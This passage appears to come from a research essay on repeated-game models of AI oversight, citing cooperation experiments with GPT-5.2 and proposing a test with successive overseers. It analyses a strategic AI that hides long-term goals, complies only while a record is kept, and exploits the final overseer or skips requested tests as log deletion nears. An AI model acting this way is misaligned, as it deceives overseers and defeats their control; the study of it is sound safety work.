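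In the worked example, an agency that instructed a strategic AI to ignore the future would make it less safe, because the AI would then exploit every overseer. The instruction could help prevent an AI from waiting for a better chance to take control, but only if it changed what the AI really wanted. An AI with hidden long-term goals could follow the instruction in a game and still pursue those goals elsewhere.

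An older experiment also suggests that language models may not respond much to a stated discount factor. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) studied simple programs that learn by trial and error how much each action pays. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, these programs cooperated more when later rounds counted for more, as people do. ChatGPT was given only a written description of the payoffs, and its cooperation hardly depended on the weight of later rounds or the reward for cooperating.

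### People who play against an AI

How human overseers react matters as much as how the AI behaves. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing.

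With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 35%. The actual chance was 80%, so trust was possible but not guaranteed.

| Partner and communication | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before the first round | 84% |
| AI, a chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | About 77% |

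A single conversation produced most of the cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chats added little because the AI was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games in ten, and when cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first. The gap between AI and human partners was no longer statistically detectable in the last three games.

People also used different strategies with AI and human partners. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of those playing the AI cooperated whatever it did, compared with 15% of those playing another person. The most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which nobody seemed to use against the AI. These estimates are uncertain because there were too few defections to show clearly how people would respond to one.

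If the estimates are right, people may trust a friendly AI regardless of what it does. GPT-5.2 did not take much advantage of this, but an AI that maximized only its own payoff could.

People almost always cooperated after promising to, but when a partner defected, they carried out the punishment they had threatened only about half of the time. In the worked example, if each exploitation led to permanent restriction only half of the time, the AI would need a discount factor of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2 to keep complying. A very patient AI would still comply, but one that expected early replacement might not.

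### A test with successive overseers

Camerer and Weigelt's lenders take turns and inherit a record of earlier play, like the overseers in the theory. In each of the model experiments above, however, the AI plays with the same partner or group throughout a game. Most of these games last two to 20 rounds, and the prompt often states when they will end. The models play for points they cannot spend, while people in the laboratory can earn money. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour as a result.

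A closer test would have a model play the agency's maintenance agent under a long series of overseers. Each overseer would be a different person, paid only for the results of her own period, and would see her predecessors' record. The researchers would tell every overseer that one agent in ten was a program that always complied, just as Camerer and Weigelt created a known share of honest borrowers.

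The researchers could then vary how long the record lasts before they erase it. With the worked example's payoffs and no discounting, a strategic AI should always comply until four periods remain, then randomise for three periods and exploit the last overseer.

| Periods before the record is erased | Strategic AI may first exploit an overseer in | Model that defects only in a last round does so in |
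|---|---|---|
| 5 | Period 2 | Period 5 |
| 10 | Period 7 | Period 10 |
| 20 | Period 17 | Period 20 |

A model that valued compliance for its own sake would comply in every period of all three versions, while one that ignored the future would exploit its first overseer. The researchers could also add a version in which overseers receive no record. A strategic model would then have no reason to comply, so compliance would be evidence of another motive.

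Giving the model something to lose would be harder. The researchers could train it on the game's payoffs, as Kasberger and colleagues did with their learning programs, but this would show what training can produce rather than an existing model's preferences. They could instead use real maintenance work, in which delegation means giving the model permissions and exploitation means skipping tests that an overseer asked for. The prompt would not need to describe a game or mention a final round. An ordinary notice could give the date when the agency would delete its old logs, and the researchers could check whether the model's work changed as that date approached.
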